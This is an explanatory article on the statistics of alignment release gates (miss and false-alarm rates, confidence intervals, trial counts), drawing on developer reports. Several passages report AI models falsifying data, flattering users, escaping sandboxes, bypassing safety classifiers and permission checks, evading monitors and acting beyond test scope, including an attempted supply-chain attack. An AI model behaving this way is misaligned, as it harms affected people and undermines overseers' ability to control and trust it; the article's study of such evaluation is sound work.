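# Statistical power and error rates of alignment evaluations used as release gates

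## What an alignment release gate decides and how it can be wrong

AI developers test new models before releasing them. Some tests measure skill, such as whether the model can write working code. Alignment evaluations measure conduct, such as how often the model deceives its user, cheats on a task or oversteps its permissions. Bad results can hold a release back. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authorised scope, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

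A developer deciding whether to release a model has observed it in hundreds or thousands of staged situations and must infer from them how it will behave in millions of real ones. The developer can make the mistake of releasing a bad model or blocking a good one. How often each mistake happens depends on the design of the test, and for a simple test the developer can calculate this beforehand.

### One trial, from prompt to score

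A propensity evaluation tests how often a model does something undesired when it could do otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model that came before GPT-6.1 Astra, describes a very simple one. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable.

Suppose a model is asked what a museum charges for admission this month. It calls the search tool, gets an error, perhaps tries again, and then writes a final message to the user. A grader, which may be a person or another model, reads that message. The grader records a failure if the message gives a price from memory as though the model had just looked it up, and a pass if the message admits that the search did not work, even if the price it gives is wrong. One scored run of the model in one test situation, or scenario, is called a trial. The developer runs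 many trials, and the share that end in failure is the measured failure rate. OpenAI found that, at the highest reasoning setting, its older model GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Any current model can write "I could not search for this", and the trial tests whether it does. A capability evaluation instead tests what a model can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains, so it has the capability but not the propensity.

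A single harmful output, if testers can reproduce it, is strong evidence that a model is capable of producing it. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a run of harmless outputs provides almost no evidence of whether the model is capable of it. For a propensity, one failure shows only that the rate is above zero, so the developer has to estimate the rate from a sample.

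Propensity tests also have to separate propensity from capability, since a model that leaves a barrier alone may be unable to break it. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) give the model a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which would complete its task. They tell the model that both tools achieve the same result and warn it about the consequences of using the harmful one. Then they make the safe tool return errors. Using the harmful tool takes no special skill, so the result reflects the model's choice rather than its capability.

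### The four outcomes

A release gate is a rule or review that a model must pass before its developer deploys it. It can be a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of failures, or a committee that considers the numbers along with other evidence. Deployment includes internal use, and OpenAI runs a "blocking alignment evaluation process" for GPT-6 Astra before its own staff may use the model. The gate ends in a decision to release the model or stop it, and the model's true behaviour is either acceptable or not.

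| True behaviour | Gate stops the model | Gate passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | False alarm | Correct release |
| Unacceptable | Correct stop | Miss |

A gate raises a false alarm when it stops a model whose true behaviour is acceptable, and it misses when it passes a model whose true behaviour is unacceptable. Power is the probability that a test detects a problem of a stated size when the problem is there, so a gate with 80% power against a problem misses it 20% of the time. The size has to be stated because power depends on it, and almost any test has high power against a model that lies in half its trials.

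The textbook names for the two errors, Type I and Type II, are ambiguous for release gates because they depend on the starting hypothesis. A statistical test checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. Rejecting a true starting hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. If the starting hypothesis is "this model is safe", a false alarm is Type I and a miss is Type II. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical study of release gates, uses these labels. But a cautious regulator might start from "this model is unsafe" and require the developer to refute it. The labels then swap, and releasing an unsafe model is a Type I error. So a developer who reports a "5% Type I error rate" may mean that the gate holds back 5% of safe models or that it releases 5% of unsafe ones.

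The starting hypothesis also determines what happens when there is little evidence. With very few trials, the data can reject neither hypothesis, so a developer who presumes the model is safe releases it, while one who presumes it is unsafe holds it back. Who should bear the burden of proof depends on consequences and responsibility, and can't be settled statistically. The terms for errors can still be defined by outcome, so that a "miss" always means releasing a bad model, whichever hypothesis the developer started from.

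### A gate of 100 trials

In a hypothetical gate, a developer considers a model acceptable if it misbehaves in 0.3% of trials and unacceptable if it misbehaves in 1%. The developer runs 100 independent trials and releases the model only if it misbehaves in none of them.

That sounds strict. In fact the gate passes the unacceptable model about 37% of the time, and it stops the acceptable one about 26% of the time. Its power against a 1% failure rate is therefore about 63%. The same gate is very good at catching worse models, and would stop one that misbehaves in 5% of trials more than 99 times out of 100. The trouble is confined to low rates. (A model at 0.6% belongs to neither class. The gate passes it a little more than half the time, and the developer has not said which outcome would be the mistake.)

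Some of the best current models misbehave at low rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested it on a simulated research task. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

The developer could reduce false alarms by tolerating one failure in the 100 trials. This would cut the false-alarm rate from 26% to about 4%, but double the miss rate to about 74%. With a fixed number of trials, moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in simulations of a release tool for systems that look up documents before answering. With 20 to 200 test cases, the tool's laxer setting promoted 30% to 44% of candidates that had got worse and held up 17% to 39% of those that had not changed.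 The stricter setting promoted 22% to 35% of the worsened candidates and held up 24% to 49% of the unchanged ones. Both error rates are large, though the tool sends some of the candidates it holds up to human review rather than refusing them.

People easily read too much into a clean result. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. For no failures in 100 trials, a one-sided 95% interval runs from zero to about 3%. By that standard, the result can't distinguish a model with the 0.3% failure rate the developer wants from one with the 1% rate it fears, because both rates are inside the interval. Kaur calculates that no failures in 520 trials would lower the upper end to 0.57%, which excludes 1%.

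The share of released models that are bad differs from the miss rate because it also depends on how many of the candidates are bad. If 50 of 100 candidates are unacceptable, the invented gate releases about 37 good models and 18 bad ones, so about a third of the models it releases are bad. If only 10 of the 100 are unacceptable, the share falls to about one in twenty, even though the gate and its miss rate haven't changed.

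### What each error costs

A miss releases a misbehaving model to the public, which harms users and outsiders and then reduces trust. Agents built on OpenAI's models gained improper access to an Australian government health statistics portal, websites of US federal agencies and Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised to Australia for its handling of the incident there and promised to explain how it would "rebuild trust". These cases are better evidence of the harm such behaviour causes than of gates failing. Many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, as Mint notes, so a gate placed just before public launch would not have prevented them.

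The first effect of a false alarm is delay. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over several weeks, and paused certain training for two weeks, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI was responding to real incidents, but a developer that stops because of a chance result can lose about as much time, and its users wait longer for a better model.

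The developer may then retrain the model to remove a fault it never had. This wastes computing power and can make the model worse. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task meets friction. More training in caution has little benefit for a model that was already acceptable, and it may make the model lazier.

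Stopping an acceptable model can also damage the safety staff's credibility, though this harm is harder to quantify. In the invented example, if the staff stop such a model and somebody repeats the 100 trials, the repeat shows no failures about 74% of the time. Colleagues whose launch was delayed by a failure that did not recur will probably take the next warning less seriously, even though it may be correct.

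A miss may come to light once the model is in use, but a false alarm almost never does, because a withheld model produces no record of good behaviour that could show it was safe. Counting known mistakes will therefore tend to understate false alarms. Kaur reduces the weighing of the two errors to a single ratio, the harm from deploying an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, but someone still has to choose its value.

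### Errors that more trials do not reduce

The 37% and 26% error rates come entirely from sampling error, the chance variation in which trials end in failure. With a threshold between 0.3% and 1%, running enough trials can bring both rates arbitrarily close to zero.

Systematic error is a gap between the rate that the test measures and the rate that matters, and it does not shrink as the developer runs more trials. In *PropensityBench*, OpenAI's o4-mini model chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool had an alarming name, and 59.3% of the time when Sehwag and colleagues gave it a harmless-sounding one, even though the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. More trials with the alarming names would have made the 15.8% estimate more precise without revealing the higher rate.

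Kaur argues that a model has no single true failure rate, because the rate also depends on how testers elicit the behaviour, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. A gate that refers to a 1% failure rate therefore has to specify these conditions.

Systematic error can make the measured rate of misbehaviour too high, which produces false alarms, or too low, which produces misses. Testers often choose scenarios because they provoke misbehaviour, and for that reason OpenAI warns that the rates in its coding-deception test should not be expected to match those in ordinary use. A model that recognises it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo gave little weight to GPT-6 Astra's low rates partly because the model so often said it suspected it was being evaluated. But OpenAI reports, in a post on how it measures alignment, that models which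 reason a great deal about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

A test may also measure the wrong thing altogether. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to questionnaires about what it would do in hypothetical situations are unlikely to represent what it does as an agent with tools and a stream of emails, files and chat messages to handle. Psychologists would say that such a questionnaire lacks construct validity.

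A larger sample can make a gate more likely to pass a bad model if the tests understate the model's failure rate. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases in real use, but in only 0.5% of trials because something about the test scenarios halves the rate. The gate of 100 trials passes this model about 61% of the time. A more powerful gate might use 10,000 trials and stop any model with a failure rate above 0.6%. If the test rate matched the rate in use, this gate would almost never make either error. Because the test rate is only half the real one, the gate passes the bad model about 93% of the time. A typical result would be 50 failures in 10,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37% to 0.66%. This interval is narrow and correctly calculated, but it excludes the 1% failure rate in real use.

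## How developers use alignment results in release decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long alignment assessments with their models, but they give no maximum acceptable rate of misbehaviour in their reasoning for recent releases. Instead, their staff judge many results together. Because no fixed rule connects the results to the decision, these real gates are harder to analyse than the hypothetical gate of 100 trials.

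### What an assessment contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. About fifty pages are on alignment and cover incidents from use inside the company, the model's behavior during training, its honesty, its internal workings and its ability to evade oversight if it tried.

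The broadest test is an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of tool calls and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scores what the tested model did. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method as Anthropic used it in April 2026, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions and scored on roughly 30 dimensions. These sessions are not independent trials, because they share scenario descriptions and the investigator is trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they were independent and none ended in failure, the 95% interval would run from zero to about 0.13%, below the 0.3% that the invented gate accepts. That calculation also requires a count of failures, whereas the judge scores how badly the model behaved.

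Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it found slightly worse overall on this audit than Claude Opus 5, and better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. If a rule had required that no model behave worse than its predecessor, the outcome would have depended on which model counted as the predecessor. Mythos 5.1 would have passed if compared with Mythos 5, the previous model in its own line, but failed if compared with Opus 5, which Anthropic had called its most aligned model to date on the same audit.

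Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). This rate isn't directly comparable with the invented gate's acceptable rate, which is thirty times higher, because the gate's rate is per task and an agent can produce many completions in one task. If each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of an incident, about 1% of tasks with 100 completions would contain one, and 1% is the rate the invented gate is meant to stop. The monitoring figure also includes only the incidents that the monitors caught.

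OpenAI builds many of its tests around failures it has already seen. When its staff find a way that a model misbehaves, they often write a fixed set of tasks to provoke that behaviour and run the tasks on later models. OpenAI says the tests in its GPT-6.2 system cards check, among other things, whether agents bypass an explicit denial, conceal an obstacle from the user, destroy data or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

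OpenAI also tests new models by replaying real work. For coding tasks, a second language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session, so the new model can act differently from the old one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

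The overview gives the number of tasks, 54,000, but not the number of flags, and the strength of the comparison depends on the number of flags. If Sol had 20 flags and Astra 10, a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in ten even if the two models behaved identically. With 200 flags against 100, it would almost never occur by chance. Both cases fit "roughly half", and the number of tasks doesn't help distinguish them. Apollo Research's result for the same model, 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, is much easier to use because it includes both numbers.

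OpenAI's third approach, which is adversarial, gives auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them alter tasks and surroundings until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This is a good way to discover failures, but its weight in a release decision depends on how often the same search would make an acceptable model misbehave. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If an audit provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a clean audit cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If the rate for safe models is 85% instead, a clean audit cuts the odds by only a third.

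### How incidents changed a risk rating

Anthropic uses its evidence to give a verbal rating of the risk that misalignment, meaning undesired goals or conduct in its models, leads to catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports this rating with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The third claim, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, has four supports: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question.

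One worse result need not change a conclusion that rests on many pieces of evidence. On LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The test measures capability, but a clean propensity result is less reassuring when the model can hide misbehaviour. Anthropic replied that it now uses a stronger monitor. Mythos Preview had evaded the old monitor in 15% of attempts, while Mythos 5.1 evades the new one in 22% with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Anthropic concluded that its claim about covert ability was not significantly weaker, and the rating did not change.

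The alignment risk rating had risen shortly before, for a different reason, from "very low" in Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to "low" in the August report. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but adds that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

One such incident became public on 4 August. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack,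 which means tampering with software or services that the victims rely on.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. Forty-three runs are enough to detect a rate this high. They all involved one kind of task under unusual conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves for ordinary users. It also doesn't prove that the "very low" rating in June was wrong, because that rating was about the risk of catastrophe. But the conduct was serious enough to make Anthropic less confident in its own argument.

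Graders of such a test must decide whether to excuse a model that believed no real people were involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation at AISI and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models and recommend treating the misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Excluding those runs from a release gate would lower the measured failure rate without any change in the model's behaviour.

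### Where a numerical limit would have fallen

Anthropic has since published a comparison that allows a rough test of cut-offs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The company counted how often each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox. The intervals below assume 1,800 independent scenarios, and the last column applies an invented limit of 5%.

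| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Approximate 95% interval | Under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4% to 4.0% | Pass |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6% to 4.2% | Pass |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.2% to 6.2% | Stop, narrowly |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 19% to 23% | Stop |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 37% to 41% | Stop |

A 5% limit would have blocked three models that Anthropic released, and a 1% limit would have blocked all five. The releases weren't necessarily mistakes, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. The test therefore forces a choice between failing the task and breaking out, which ordinary work seldom does. The scores alone aren't enough to determine whether a sensible limit for this test would be 5% or 25%. They are more useful for ranking models. The drop from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, while the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is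 about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be chance. Some of the drop might still come from models recognising the test, since Mythos 5.2 and its Fable twin voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model did.

Outside testers do not set the missing limit either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and saw its scores on 212 benchmarks. METR studied the model's ability to automate AI research and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. AISI and METR both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Some evaluators now work inside the companies and have the right to publish their findings.

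OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but harder to monitor because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. A rule requiring improvement on every measure would have blocked Astra's release. OpenAI released it and extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, which required significant computing power. Developers can therefore release a model with an added safeguard, rather than only releasing it as it stands or withholding it. The gate's error rates then depend partly on how well that safeguard works.

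### Thresholds in the frameworks and the EU Code

The companies do use numbers in their safety frameworks, the standing policies for handling severe risks, but mostly to assess capabilities. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, which contributed to the view that it might help people with basic training make known biological weapons. Anthropic kept the corresponding safeguards and released the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI responded with stronger protections. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on capability levels.

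Anthropic's framework covers misalignment but does not express it as a rate. The relevant threat applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and conceal it. Mythos 5.1 meets this description, as some earlier models did, so it receives the argued rating described above. The update for Mythos 5.1 does not specify a rating that would have blocked the release.

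A dispute over AI research shows that people can still disagree about whether a model has met a numerical threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times for Mythos 5.2, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model, the estimate was 2 or more. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, while thezvi argues that a company that cannot rule out 2 must act as though it had reached 2. The two sides agree about the data but disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which the threshold does not specify.

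The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic names it as one of the regimes its compliance framework serves. The code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control. Evaluations must be internally valid (sound as experiments), externally valid (informative about conditions outside the test) and reproducible. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on capabilities and optionally propensities, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments.

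The Code's wording comes close to requiring a statistical gate, but it sets no sample size, maximum rate of misbehaviour or acceptable rate of misses. A developer could satisfy it with either a limit on a propensity test or tiers that don't involve propensity.

Anthropic's advice to other developers goes further than some of the reporting described above. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic urged developers to report statistical uncertainty, check AI graders against human experts, and document test settings so that others can reproduce the results. Anthropic also conceded that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests that people designed.

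### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented miss by a large developer's release process involved sycophancy, rather than hacking or sabotage. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

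The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so training a model partly on their approval can teach it to agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

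Before launch, the model went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's launch evaluations tracked it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because the other results were good.

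By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery raises that measure. The model would also have passed any cut-off on the existing scores. Only the testers signalled a problem. OpenAI was already using human judgement when it decided that their impressions did not outweigh the numbers, so the case is only limited support for relying on human judgement. One success also doesn't show how reliable such impressions are, because a tester who feels uneasy about every new model will also feel uneasy about the bad ones.

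OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and changed its rules. It promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying models before launch. The new rules set no threshold for how strong a qualitative warning must be to stop a release.

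### The case for judgement over cut-offs

The developers' main argument for holistic judgement is that no set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter. OpenAI's fixed tests check for known failures, and the GPT-4o case shows that they can miss new ones. Production use reveals other failures, but rare ones may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action also prevent developers from seeing what the model would have done next. Because each source of evidence has different gaps, OpenAI combines them and doesn't base its decisions on test scores alone.

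The same score can also mean different things for different models. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Anthropic's figures, which cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), are consistent with this. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A limit chosen for the older model might therefore be too lenient or too strict for the newer one. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse. Readers therefore can't correct for it, and any holistic judgement that relies on the audit is weaker too.

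The objection to relying on judgement is that almost any result can be made to fit a decision to release. thezvi accepts Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 and thinks most such decisions turn out well, but worries about starting from the previous argument and considering only what has changed. Changes that are each small enough to accept may add up to one that is not. He asks which biology and cybersecurity results would have changed Anthropic's mind, and the same question applies to alignment. Unless someone can answer it before the tests, there is no way to work out how often the process would miss a bad model.

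Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that a model fails 1% of the time, rather than 0.5%, by a factor of about 14. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. For the rarest harms, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI say they do. But the same calculation shows that the suites are large enough to support a cut-off for common misbehaviour, so their size doesn't justify the lack of one. Going outside a sandbox in 21% of scenarios is not rare, and a developer could have set an acceptable rate for that test in advance.

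## How many trials a claim needs

Once a developer has chosen an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, the number of trials needed depends on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. For simplicity, the figures below assume that trials are independent and that each has the same probability, p, of ending in failure. Real trials often share prompts or scenarios, which usually makes them less informative than the same number of independent trials, so the figures are best read as minimums.

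### What a clean run rules out

If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The hypothetical 100-trial gate therefore passes a model with a 1% failure rate 37% of the time (0.99^100), which is its miss rate, and blocks a model with a 0.3% failure rate 26% of the time (1 − 0.997^100), which is its false-alarm rate.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run, meaning one with no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A model with a higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons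 who have not yet had a particular disaster in a series of more than 30 operations.

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, and below 0.01% takes almost 30,000. Many safety benchmarks are much smaller than that. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would still show no failures 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

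Treating the upper limit as a best guess can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious 95% bound may backfire when it is used in further calculations. Suppose a developer has an old model known to fail in 1% of trials and a new one with no failures in 100 trials. If the developer enters the new model's failure rate as 3%, its upper limit, the old model looks three times safer and stays in use, even though the new model's clean record is evidence in its favour.

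### Intervals around a few failures

When a test does produce failures, the exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the value of p at which the observed count or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the value at which the observed count or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Apollo Research's 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra give an interval from 0.10% to 0.27% if the runs were independent. The whole interval is below 0.3%, so the model's rate on that test is acceptable by the invented standard.

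Most error bars on AI tests come from an approximation based on the normal distribution, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. If the model never fails during the test, r is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. After one failure in 100 trials, the approximation gives an interval from −1% to 3%, whereas the exact interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. The formula estimates the noise from the observed rate, so a lucky run with few failures lowers both the measured failure rate and the apparent uncertainty.

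Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true score. They simulated tests of models whose true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Most of those scores were far from zero, and coverage is much lower for rare failures. If a model fails in 1% of trials, 100 trials will include no failures 37% of the time, which produces a zero-width interval at zero that misses the true rate. Overall coverage is then about 63%. For a model that fails in 0.3% of trials, it is about 26%.

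Bowyer and colleagues regard the shortcut as adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. For rare failures, though, the expected number of failures matters more than the number of trials. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of showing no failures in a test of that size, and the interval then collapses as before.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer two alternatives for small tests. The Wilson interval calculates the noise at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, and gives 0.2% to 5.4% for one failure in 100. A Bayesian interval starts from a stated belief about the rate, such as that all rates are equally likely, and updates it with the data. The exact interval's advantage at a release gate is that it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, while the alternatives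 can fall somewhat short at particular rates. The choice hardly matters for a clean run, since the upper limit after 100 clean trials is 2.9% with the Bayesian interval and 3.0% with the exact one.

### Trading misses for false alarms

The simplest way to reduce misses is to run more trials and still allow no failures. With 299 trials, the invented gate passes the unacceptable model only 5% of the time. But it also stops the acceptable model 59% of the time, because the extra trials give a model with a 0.3% failure rate many more chances to fail once. The table shows what happens when the gate tolerates some failures.

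| Trials | Failures allowed | Miss: passes a model at 1% | False alarm: stops a model at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 37% | 26% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 4% |
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 59% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 1,184 | 6 | 5% | 7% |
| 1,312 | 7 | 5% | 5% |

The gate with 1,184 trials is about as good at stopping the bad model as the one with 299, and it makes far fewer false alarms. In 1,184 trials, the bad model fails about 12 times on average and the good one between 3 and 4 times, so a limit of six failures separates them fairly well. A rule that allows no failures doesn't distinguish between them in this way, because it rejects a model that fails once in 1,184 trials just as it rejects one that fails fifty times.

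Allowing failures may look lax, and a developer would have trouble explaining to the public that its gate permits six deceptions. But a few failures in a large test can be evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur's figures imply that one failure in 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model's rate is 1%, rather than 0.5%, by a factor of nearly seven. A model at 1% would usually have failed about five times. (The argument applies to behaviour that the developer is willing to accept at some low rate. If a single instance would be intolerable, the acceptable rate is zero and a different kind of evidence has to carry the case.)

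Factories have long faced the same problem when deciding whether to accept a batch of parts after inspecting a sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes such a test by its sample size and the largest number of defective items in the sample that still lets the batch through. The standard way to judge a plan is by its operating characteristic (OC) curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the true share of defective items in the batch. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* explains that the user picks an acceptable and a rejectable quality level, and a tolerated risk for each. These risks are called the producer's risk, which corresponds to a false alarm here, and the consumer's risk, which corresponds to a miss.

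A release gate's curve gives the chance of passing at every failure rate, including rates the developer has not classified. These points are from the curves of three of the gates above.

| True failure rate | 100 trials, none allowed | 299 trials, none allowed | 1,184 trials, six allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 74% | 41% | 93% |
| 0.6% | 55% | 17% | 43% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
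| 2% | 13% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the acceptable failure rate and fall to zero before the unacceptable one. The curve of a zero-failure gate starts falling as soon as the failure rate rises above zero, and more trials only make it fall faster. With 299 trials, the gate stops about a quarter of the models that fail once in 1,000 trials, which is a third of the acceptable rate. A larger test that allows more failures has a curve with a flat top and then a steep drop, which is the reason to run the extra trials.

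The number of trials depends heavily on the gap between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. If the acceptable rate were 0.5% instead of 0.3%, keeping both errors at 5% would take about 3,140 trials rather than 1,312, with up to 22 failures allowed. A developer who names only an unacceptable rate therefore hasn't determined how many trials are needed. All these error rates assume that the developer fixes the number of trials beforehand and doesn't stop as soon as the count looks good.

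### Comparing two models

Developers often claim that a new model misbehaves less than the last one. This needs more data than showing that one model is below a fixed limit, because chance affects both measurements. For two models with rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of trials per model is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

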